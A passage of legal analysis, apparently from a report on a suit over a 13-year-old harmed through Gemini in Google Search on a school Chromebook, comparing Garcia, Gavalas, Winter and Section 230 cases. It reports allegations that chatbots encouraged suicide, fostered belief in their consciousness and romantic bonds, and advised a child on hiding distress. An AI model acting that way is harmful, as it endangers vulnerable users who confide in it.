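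Google may have kept a copy of the conversations on its servers even if the history in Emma's account is empty. Some record survives, because her lawyers quote her messages. It might come from the browser or the school's monitoring software, which could have captured what she typed without all of Gemini's replies. If Google has the full conversations, the family can demand them in discovery. If Google never kept them, the family will have to prove what Gemini told Emma from fragments and her memory, and will find it harder to argue that Google was hiding transcripts.

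## Garcia and Gavalas: whether a chatbot is a product or protected speech

Both of the family's strict-liability claims require AI Mode to be a product. Google argues in another lawsuit that a chatbot's words are not a product, and AI companies also invoke the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in a case that involved a different chatbot but also named Google as a defendant.

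### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* summarises the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia. Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, fell in love with one, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his decline. In February 2024 he asked that character what would happen if he came home to her right then. The reply urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

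Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On May 20, 2025, she dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and let the rest go ahead. Like any ruling on a motion to dismiss, her order did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

### Defects in an app and ideas in a conversation

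The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, so product-liability law did not apply. Florida follows a standard summary of American injury law that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated things that are not solid objects.

Courts had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They had rejected claims that a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book was defective because its content inspired violence or a death. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court allowed a product claim over the ride-hailing company's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The alleged defect was in how the app worked rather than in any idea it expressed.

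Conway divided Garcia's allegations along the same line. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. Garcia alleged that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas expressed in it.

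But the harm to Sewell still came through conversations, so Conway had to connect them to the design. She reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this goes too far, because bad advice in a book also reaches readers only because somebody printed it. The reasoning works well for the missing age check, since a check could have kept a 14-year-old off the app whatever the characters said. It works less well for the human mannerisms, which reached Sewell only as words on a screen.

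### Why the judge would not yet call the output speech

The companies relied on their users' right to receive what the chatbot writes, because a chatbot is not a person and has no free-speech rights of its own. Conway let them do this because businesses can sometimes defend their customers' rights. For example, a beer seller once challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

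The companies then had to show that the output was speech. They compared it to dialogue with video-game characters and to conversations on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind both Character.AI and Gemini.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. If a company programs an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. If the company tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which ones qualify, perhaps no human has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She was "not prepared to hold" that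 the output was speech "at this stage".

In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman stresses the words "at this stage", which left the companies free to try again with better arguments. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, criticises the ruling more directly, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. The critics have a good point about readers. If the First Amendment protects a reader's access to ideas, it isn't obvious why that protection should disappear when a machine assembled the sentences, and Conway did not really explain why it should.

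A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The companies wanted an exception. CDT and EFF supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did FIRE in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies settled with Garcia and several other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order.

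A single trial judge issued the order on an early motion under Florida law, so a California judge can consider her reasoning but is free to disagree with it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the order as confirmation that courts are extending their approach to social media design to standalone AI systems, and the law may be moving in that direction.

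### How the claims against Google survived

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and had only invested in the company and sold it cloud computing. Conway found two grounds on which Google could still be liable.

One theory was that Google had supplied a component of the app. Under Florida law, a company that helps build its part into someone else's product can be liable if this makes the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model while working at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. The founders' use of ideas that Google had already published would not have been enough to make Google liable under this theory.

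The other theory against Google was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA, an earlier language model that Character.AI's founders had worked on there. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could show that Google knew Character.AI was defective. She also distinguished Google's tailored computing services from services that a company offers to everyone.

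Emma's family needs neither route, because Google makes Gemini itself. But the LaMDA research could help with a weak part of their case, the lack of public evidence about what Google's leaders knew before December 2025. Their lawyers could request the same reports in discovery. The reports might show that Google had long known how easily people read too much into a chatbot's words, although they would not show that Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe.

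Two smaller parts of the order would also help Emma's family if a California judge agreed with them. Conway held that the companies owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed even though Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Emma's parents can make a similar allegation, though they will eventually have to prove it.

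### The mushroom book

The main authority on the other side is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. Two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and the court rejected their claims in an opinion by Judge Joseph Sneed.

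Sneed wrote that the paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression in it are not. He feared that applying strict liability to ideas would stop people from sharing them. The readers proposed a narrower rule for books that give instructions for dangerous activities. He rejected it because he saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live.

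Sneed did accept that some information can be a product. Courts had already treated aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, as products. He compared a chart to a compass, which can malfunction and lead someone over a cliff. He added that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

If Emma's case stays in federal court, *Winter* matters more to it than *Garcia* does. Sneed applied California law, and federal trial judges in California must follow his court's reading of that law unless state courts have since indicated a different one. California's state judges do not have to follow that reading.

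The decision could also defeat the family's fallback negligence claims. Sneed rejected negligence because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it sells, and he rejected a duty to warn for much the same reason. Emma's lawyers can answer that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom book, whereas Google built and trained the system that wrote to Emma and is in that respect closer to an author than a publisher.

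### Whether AI Mode is closer to the book or the compass

AI Mode has a lot in common with a reference book, since a user asks a question and gets an answer in prose. If AI Mode told someone that a poisonous mushroom was edible, the lawsuit would look very much like *Winter*. Character.AI was less like a book, and so an easier target, because its makers gave it characters with names and human mannerisms. No published account of Emma's complaint describes Gemini playing a character or claiming to be human.

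But a book contains the same text for every reader and cannot respond to what a reader confides in it. Gemini allegedly answered a particular 13-year-old thousands of times a month after she told it about her depression. Sneed's worry about frightened authors also applies less directly, since a language model won't stop writing for fear of being sued. However, Google might make Gemini refuse more questions, and other users would then lose answers they wanted.

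One way to sort the family's allegations is by whether Google could fix the alleged defect without changing what Gemini writes. Google could clearly add a switch that lets schools turn off AI Mode, or an alert to an adult, without changing Gemini's responses. The switch is the closest match to the age check in *Garcia*, because either one could have kept the child away from the chatbot entirely.

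The allegations that Gemini gave Emma information about ending her life, helped with a eulogy and advised her on hiding her distress fail the test because they are complaints about content. In federal court, *Winter* would probably defeat a strict-liability claim based on them alone. The family could cite Sneed's remark about software. Google says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, so if they failed, the software arguably did not yield the result for which Google designed it. But Sneed said only that software "may be" like a compass, and the case was not about software.

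The failure to end a conversation during a crisis is harder to classify. A rule that closes the chat is a software function, but it also replaces Gemini's next reply with a different message. A judge who followed Conway would probably let this claim go to a jury, but one who started from *Winter* might not.

AI Mode's place in a search engine gives Google a better free-speech argument than Character Technologies had. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choice of which political results to show. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court similarly treated social media platforms' selection and arrangement of other people's material as expression. Google can argue that AI Mode also selects and presents material from the web. That argument suits a summary of news articles much better than a eulogy written for one child. It could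 also weaken a defense under Section 230, which protects services from liability for what others have written, because that defense becomes harder to use the more Google presents the answers as its own expression.

In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court dismissed a suit by the family of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs, but noted that Osbourne had not been interacting live with particular listeners. Gemini allegedly did interact with Emma, so her lawyers can reasonably argue that her case is different.

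### Gavalas v. Google

A judge may have to decide these questions about Gemini itself in *Gavalas v. Google*, the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide. His father filed it in federal court in Northern California on March 4, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini’s alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) lists claims including design defect, failure to warn and negligence. The suit also claims wrongful death and breach of California's unfair-competition law.

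ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* describes allegations that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had to fight a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. After Jonathan went on a failed "mission" near Miami International Airport, Gemini allegedly urged him to kill himself. He died on October 2, 2025.

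Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It added that "AI models are not perfect". If the chat records confirm this account, they may help Google show that it took care and that Jonathan had chances to get help. They could also help his father, because software that detected a crisis many times and kept the conversation going arguably needed a way to stop.

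In its May 2026 motion to dismiss, Google argued that the complaint is really about Gemini's output, although it is framed around Gemini's design. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google said courts have consistently rejected product claims over ideas, partly to avoid "difficult" questions about free speech. If the judge accepts this argument, the product-liability claims could fail without any ruling on whether Gemini's words are protected speech. Legal news services had not reported a decision by early December 2026, though the court's docket may already show one.

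The statement about Gemini identifying itself as an AI would help Google less in Emma's case. Jonathan allegedly believed Gemini was a conscious being, so what it told him about its nature matters a great deal. But Emma called it "ai" in one of the messages her lawyers quote, and her family's complaint is that she could not stop using it.

### Other cases in 2026

A California state court may face the same questions in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, like Emma's complaint, includes strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains that the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test.

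OpenAI's main public defence has been to dispute causation. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Google could make the first argument against Emma, but the second would be harder because her parents say she had no history of mental illness. No ruling in *Raine* on product status or free speech was publicly known by early December 2026.

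The related rulings and arguments reported so far leave both questions open:

- In April 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit claiming that ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the dispute was about overlapping cases in state court, and not about whether ChatGPT is a product.
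- A widow is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument against a First Amendment defence, but no decision on it.
- In July 2026 a Delaware judge let new questions about AI stand over in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. According to Claims Journal (2026), one was his claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot.

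The state-court version of the murder-suicide case could matter more. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a California court has combined it with a dozen other suits against OpenAI. A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect many families at once, and Emma's lawyers would cite it if it supported their case.

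### Emma's position compared with Sewell's and Jonathan's

Emma was a year younger than Sewell, and 23 years younger than Jonathan was when he died. Her age makes the danger easier to foresee and strengthens the argument for safeguards aimed at children, but it does not remove the free-speech problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have First Amendment rights too.

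Emma's access through school probably helps her more. She needed the Chromebook for her classes, and her school had tried to keep chatbots off it, whereas Sewell downloaded an app and later paid $9.99 a month for it. Google could still invoke pupils' right to read what Gemini writes, but a claim over the missing switch is only that schools should be able to decide what runs on their accounts, which would leave everyone else free to use AI Mode.

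The search setting hurts the family's case because AI Mode resembles a reference work and courts have protected search results. But it also helps them in one way, because Emma allegedly came across the chatbot during an ordinary search, while Jonathan and Sewell each sought one out. Where Google placed AI Mode and whether anyone could remove it are questions of design.

Emma's survival doesn't change whether AI Mode is a product, but her testimony may help tie her injury to its features, for example if she says a locked screen would have stopped her. Google may argue that much of her harm was psychological, which it couldn't argue if she had died. Product-liability law developed around physical injuries, so her lawyers will want evidence of the self-harm mentioned in the complaint as well as of her distress.

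## Earlier Chromebook suits and the Section 230 defence

Google may also rely on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content from someone else. Before Emma's case, the EdTech Law Center had filed two suits against Google over harm that children allegedly suffered through school Chromebooks. In July 2026 a federal judge said Section 230 would probably defeat a suit that closely matches one of them. In both earlier suits the harmful material came from a stranger or from other websites, whereas Emma's family complains mainly about text that Google's own software generated.

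### Z.G. and M.C.

The firm filed *Z.G. v. Google* in a California state court in June 2025. According to Nhando (2026), in *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks*, the plaintiff is a ten-year-old girl whom an "anonymous predator" sexually victimised through Discord, a messaging platform she reached on her school Chromebook. Her complaint alleges that Google shipped the laptops to schools with "virtually unrestricted" internet access by default.

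*M.C. v. Google* followed on October 17, 2025, in the federal court for Northern California. Money 105.5's *Class action* describes the complaint in detail. M.C., a Utah boy, got a Chromebook for remote learning in March 2020, when he was in sixth grade. At 11 he was looking up Pokémon characters, and his parents allege that Google's search algorithms led him to more sexual material with each click, first cartoons and eventually videos of real people. He allegedly became addicted to pornography, sent strangers money for explicit photos and gave out his home address. The school said its filter couldn't block the material, and he could still reach it after the school marked his account "high restriction". His parents eventually moved him to a school that uses little technology.

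The M.C. complaint accuses Google of design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and Emma's complaint repeats all four claims. The M.C. complaint also proposes a safer design, in which Google would sell school Chromebooks with the protections switched on and let administrators relax them. Schools currently have to work through more than a thousand settings, according to the complaint. M.C.'s parents also made a constitutional claim that is absent from Emma's suit. They argued that Google is so entwined with public schools that it should be liable, as a government body would be, for violating parents' right to direct their children's upbringing.

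### The July 2026 hearing

On July 2, 2026, a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a suit accusing Google of marketing Chromebooks and education tools as safe while designing them to steer children towards harmful content. The claims seemed to her to fall under Section 230 (Dinzeo, 2026, *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools*).

The case was probably M.C. The EdTech Law Center filed M.C. in federal court and Z.G. in state court, and only M.C. is mainly about search results that led a child somewhere harmful. This isn't conclusive, since Google could have moved Z.G. to federal court.

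A judge's remarks at a hearing are not a ruling, and judges sometimes change their minds while writing the decision. The news coverage is unclear on whether she has since issued a written order or whether the family has appealed. Her likely reasoning has to be inferred from the test she would have applied and from how other judges in Northern California have applied it.

### The three parts of the test

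Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason by making the user, not the service, responsible for the post.

In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a defendant must establish three things to be protected by Section 230: it provides an online service, the plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information.

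Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and men she didn't know began turning up at her workplace. Yahoo promised to take the profiles down and didn't. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving them up, because deciding what to take down is a publisher's job. But she could sue over the broken promise, because a company's duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on its being a publisher.

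Most disputes are about the second part. Federal judges in California now ask where the defendant's duty comes from and what the defendant would have to do to fulfil it. If the defendant could fulfil it only by monitoring or removing other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim.

Section 230 is a difficulty for M.C.'s family because Google Search is an online service, other people made the pornography, and redesigning search to suppress it would mean choosing which pages a child can see. The family's best answer is probably the locked default, because a Chromebook that opened only school-approved sites would not require Google to judge any page.

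That answer may not be enough. Two survivors of child sexual abuse argued that Apple should have used available technology to stop people sharing images of the abuse through iCloud. In July 2026 the court held that their claim treated Apple as the publisher of the images, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*. The plaintiffs can appeal but cannot refile, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*.

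The outcome for Z.G. is harder to predict. *Section 230 Blocks Woman's Discord Suit Over Sexual Abuse* (Curley, 2026) reports that an Ohio federal judge dismissed a suit against Discord in April 2026. The plaintiff said the platform had allowed a known sex offender to abuse her when she was a minor. Section 230 might seem to protect Google even more than Discord, since Google only supplied the laptop. But Z.G.'s lawyers can say that suing Google over a default setting does not treat it as the publisher of the predator's messages, because Google did not publish them at all.

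### Bogard v. TikTok

A claim does not get past Section 230 just because it alleges a product defect, as a group of parents found in *Bogard v. TikTok*. Joann Bogard's 15-year-old son Mason died doing the "blackout challenge", in which children choke themselves until they pass out. She and other parents reported videos of such stunts and other harmful material to YouTube and TikTok. They sued, alleging that the platforms' automated tools were defective because they found a violation in fewer than 5% of cases.

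In December 2025, Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all eight claims in the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. The parents wanted the tools to assess videos more accurately and so remove more of them. Because that would mean moderating other people's videos, Section 230 barred the product and negligence claims. DeMarchi contrasted this with *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter had made child sexual abuse images too hard to report. Twitter could fix that by simplifying its reporting process, without removing any posts.

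Section 230 did not protect YouTube's statement that it removed content that broke its rules, or TikTok's statement that it checked every report. If those statements were false, the companies could correct them without changing their moderation. The parents lost on this point too, but only because none of them claimed to have relied on the statements. Their lawyer said they were considering an appeal, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dismisses content moderation suit against Google, TikTok* (2025).

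DeMarchi also found that the claims failed even without Section 230, and some of her reasons matter to Emma's case. California has no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress, so a plaintiff usually has to show that the company broke some other duty. The parents in *Bogard* couldn't show this. They were adults who had gone looking for videos that Google had not created. Emma is a child, and her lawyers can argue that Google itself created the danger. California also limits strict liability to physical harm. DeMarchi assumed without deciding that severe distress could count, so the question remains open for Emma.

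### One feature at a time

Plaintiffs have done better in the federal litigation that combines hundreds of suits over children's use of social media. The companies, including YouTube's owner, Google, asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the whole complaint. In her November 2023 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, she rejected both sides' "all or nothing" approach and considered the platforms' features individually.

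Section 230 did not bar claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks, the lack of tools for limiting one's own use, or obstacles to deleting an account. A company can fix these without changing what its users post. Section 230 did bar claims over endless feeds, algorithms that promote addictive posts, and features that recommend children's accounts to adult strangers. It also barred claims that the platforms should have limited the length of sessions by default or blocked use late at night, because those limits would have required the platforms to show less of what other users had posted.

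Emma allegedly chatted with Gemini into the night. The ruling on late-night use would weaken her case if a court treated Gemini's replies like other people's posts, but it would hardly apply if the replies are Google's own.

A California state judge again rejected the Section 230 defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The first ended in a verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026.

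### Who provided Gemini's replies

AI Mode searches the web and builds answers from what it finds, so Google can argue that the information comes from other people. Publishers make a similar point in their complaints about it. Chegg, a homework-help company, and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google for using their content in its AI search features without paying them or giving them a meaningful way to opt out, according to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026). A judge dismissed the suits under antitrust law, so the decision does not settle who is responsible for the words of an AI answer.

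Google also has useful precedents. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), honest locksmiths complained that search engines put scammers on their maps. The search engines' software had turned vague location details from the scammers' websites into precise pins. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Section 230 still applied because the software had only converted other people's information into a different form. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) over the star ratings that Yelp calculates from its users' reviews.

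Both decisions rest on the idea that providing a neutral tool does not make a company an author. In a separate appeal in April 2026, Google (2026) argued that this line of cases made even its payment processing a publishing activity. Having stretched the idea that far, Google might well apply it to Gemini.

The family's answer starts with the statute, which treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. Several parties can provide the same information, and Google loses its protection if it helped to create the harmful part. A flat-sharing website lost its protection this way in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory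 content.

A map pin is a more precise version of something a locksmith said. It's hard to see what web page a eulogy for a living 13-year-old, or advice on hiding her self-harm from her parents, could be repeating. Gemini learned to write from other people's text, but so did every human author. Google could argue that Emma supplied the eulogy's details in her messages, but that would make her a co-author at most, and Google would still be partly responsible.

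During the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content and would not be protected by Section 230. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is not binding. Some judges have since used broader language. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman, a law professor who generally defends a broad Section 230, quotes a court's footnote denying immunity to a defendant that "contributes to and shapes the content". Goldman calls that exception illogical, and it could remove much of the law's protection, since every editor shapes content. But the family doesn't need the exception if Gemini wrote the sentences.

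Two prominent rulings on AI-written text do not settle whether Section 230 protects it, because the companies did not raise that defence. In *Garcia*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Character Technologies relied on free speech in its motion to dismiss. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. The companies may have left out Section 230 because their lawyers thought it was a weak defence for a chatbot.

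Google would probably lose the Section 230 defence over the eulogy and the advice on hiding distress. It has a better chance where AI Mode quoted or closely paraphrased a web page, which could include some of the information about ways to end her life. A court would need the full chat records and a list of the pages Gemini used for each reply to tell which material falls into each group.

If Google also calls the replies its own speech, Emma's lawyers would cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). In that case, a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended a blackout-challenge video to her. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. California judges do not have to follow that decision.

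### Switches, alerts and warnings

The claim about the missing switch for schools should survive even if a judge accepts Google's view of who wrote the replies. Such a switch resembles the parental controls in the social media litigation. The school would decide whether to use it, and Google would not have to review or remove anything.

The claim about the missing alert is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defence. Emma's messages are information that someone other than Google provided, and Google would have to monitor them to know when to alert an adult. The Ninth Circuit has asked in earlier cases whether a duty would necessarily require a company to monitor other people's content, and a judge could decide that a duty to alert would. The family can reply that Emma was writing only to Gemini, so Google was not publishing her messages to anyone, and that an alert would leave her messages unchanged.

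*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) is a good precedent for the failure-to-warn claims. The Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modelling website for not telling her that two men were using it to find women to rape, because the site could have warned her without removing any content. Judges have been less willing to allow claims that a company should have warned about harmful material in general. That is a problem for M.C.'s case, but Emma's family wants a warning about Google's own chatbot.

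M.C. and Z.G. also accuse Google of marketing Chromebooks as safe, but such vague reassurance is a poor basis for a claim. A California federal judge held in September 2026 that Section 230 barred a suit over Google's advertising of its app store as safe, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Under *Bogard*, Emma's family would have a stronger claim if they identified a specific false statement about what Google's products did, but they would still have to show that somebody relied on it.

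If a federal judge rejects the Section 230 defence, Google will probably have to wait to appeal. Meta appealed immediately after losing part of the same argument, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed its appeals for lack of jurisdiction in August 2026 (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen). Emma's lawyers could therefore get Google's documents, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considered the defence, which would give Google a reason to settle.

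### What "first known" means

AFP called Emma's suit the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI features on Chromebooks, and the New York Times was similarly cautious. The description is probably right, but only because it combines several conditions. Earlier suits against Google met some of them:

| Suit | Filed | School Chromebook | Chatbot or AI answers | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
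| *Garcia* | October 2024 | No | Yes, Character.AI | A 14-year-old's suicide |
| *Schwarz* | April 2025 | Yes | No | Secret collection of pupils' data |
| *Z.G.* | June 2025 | Yes | No | Sexual abuse by a stranger |
| *M.C.* | October 2025 | Yes | No | Addiction to pornography |
| *Gavalas* | March 2026 | No | Yes, Gemini | A 36-year-old's suicide |
| *Emma* | November 2026 | Yes | Yes, Gemini in Search | A 13-year-old's psychiatric crisis |

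Emma's suit follows others over school Chromebooks, over Gemini, and over chatbots' effects on children. The EdTech Law Center also represents the parents in *Schwarz*, the privacy suit in which Google says that schools consented to its data collection. Families filed three more complaints against Character Technologies and Google in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The Chromebook cases and the AI cases also overlap slightly. M.C.'s complaint attacks Google's search algorithms, which are AI in a broad sense, and quotes Gemini on the dangers of unrestricted internet access to show that Google understood them. But the complaint does not allege that a chatbot harmed M.C.

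The word "known" is sensible because nobody can easily search every complaint in every American state court. When M.C.'s parents sued, Straight Arrow News' *How a lawsuit against Google could impact tech giants and school districts* quoted a technology consultant who called it "the first type of lawsuit that I am aware of" to address whether Google or the schools were responsible, but the same law firm had filed Z.G. four months earlier.

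## The Los Angeles social media verdict: negligence and proof of causation

Google has already lost one jury trial over harm to a young person's mental health. On March 25, 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed or operated their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. The jurors had to decide whether a company took reasonable care and whether its carelessness caused a psychiatric illness that could have had other causes. Emma's general negligence claim depends on the same questions, although the Los Angeles case did not involve a chatbot.

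### Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in the court papers and Kaley at trial, was 20 and had started using YouTube at six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said these features made her use compulsive and led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about flaws in one's appearance. She also sued the owners of Snapchat and TikTok, but they settled shortly before the trial.

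Her lawyers had internal company documents to show the jury. One YouTube document described the goal as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction", according to *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). No comparable documents about AI Mode are public.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube had seven questions. Two concerned whether the company was negligent in its "design or operation" and whether this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The other five concerned warnings, including whether YouTube should have known that minors were in danger and would not realise it. The jury answered yes to all seven, and to all seven on the *Verdict Form* for Meta.

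Neither form refers to a defective product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product-liability claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms to be products, but she let the negligence claims continue. Emma's family might also reach a jury on a negligence claim if a court decides that AI Mode is not a product.

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). It then added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way, so YouTube's total share is $1.8 million. Kaley's lawyers told MLex that ten of the 12 jurors sided with her, and she needed nine.

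On June 9 Kuhl refused to order a new trial and again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week (Fortune, 2026). At the end of October, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with the plaintiff, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

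An appeals court could still overturn Kaley's verdict, and one jury's decision does not bind another court. In April, Nhando argued that this verdict and one against Meta in New Mexico had strengthened the EdTech Law Center's earlier Chromebook suits. Three months later, a federal judge was nevertheless inclined to dismiss a case that was probably one of those suits.

### Whether Google owed Emma a duty of care

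In California, everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others, but people usually have no duty to rescue someone from a danger they did not create. Google will probably cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court applied that limit to suicide. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of the church, talked to its pastors about his depression and later killed himself. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide, even one they could foresee. Earlier cases had imposed that duty on hospitals, which had the patient in their care. The court also worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering counselling.

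Google could make a similar argument about AI Mode, since fear of liability might lead it to make Gemini refuse to discuss sadness at all.

But Emma's parents allege that Gemini helped make her suicidal. That claim is closer to the one in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had created the danger.

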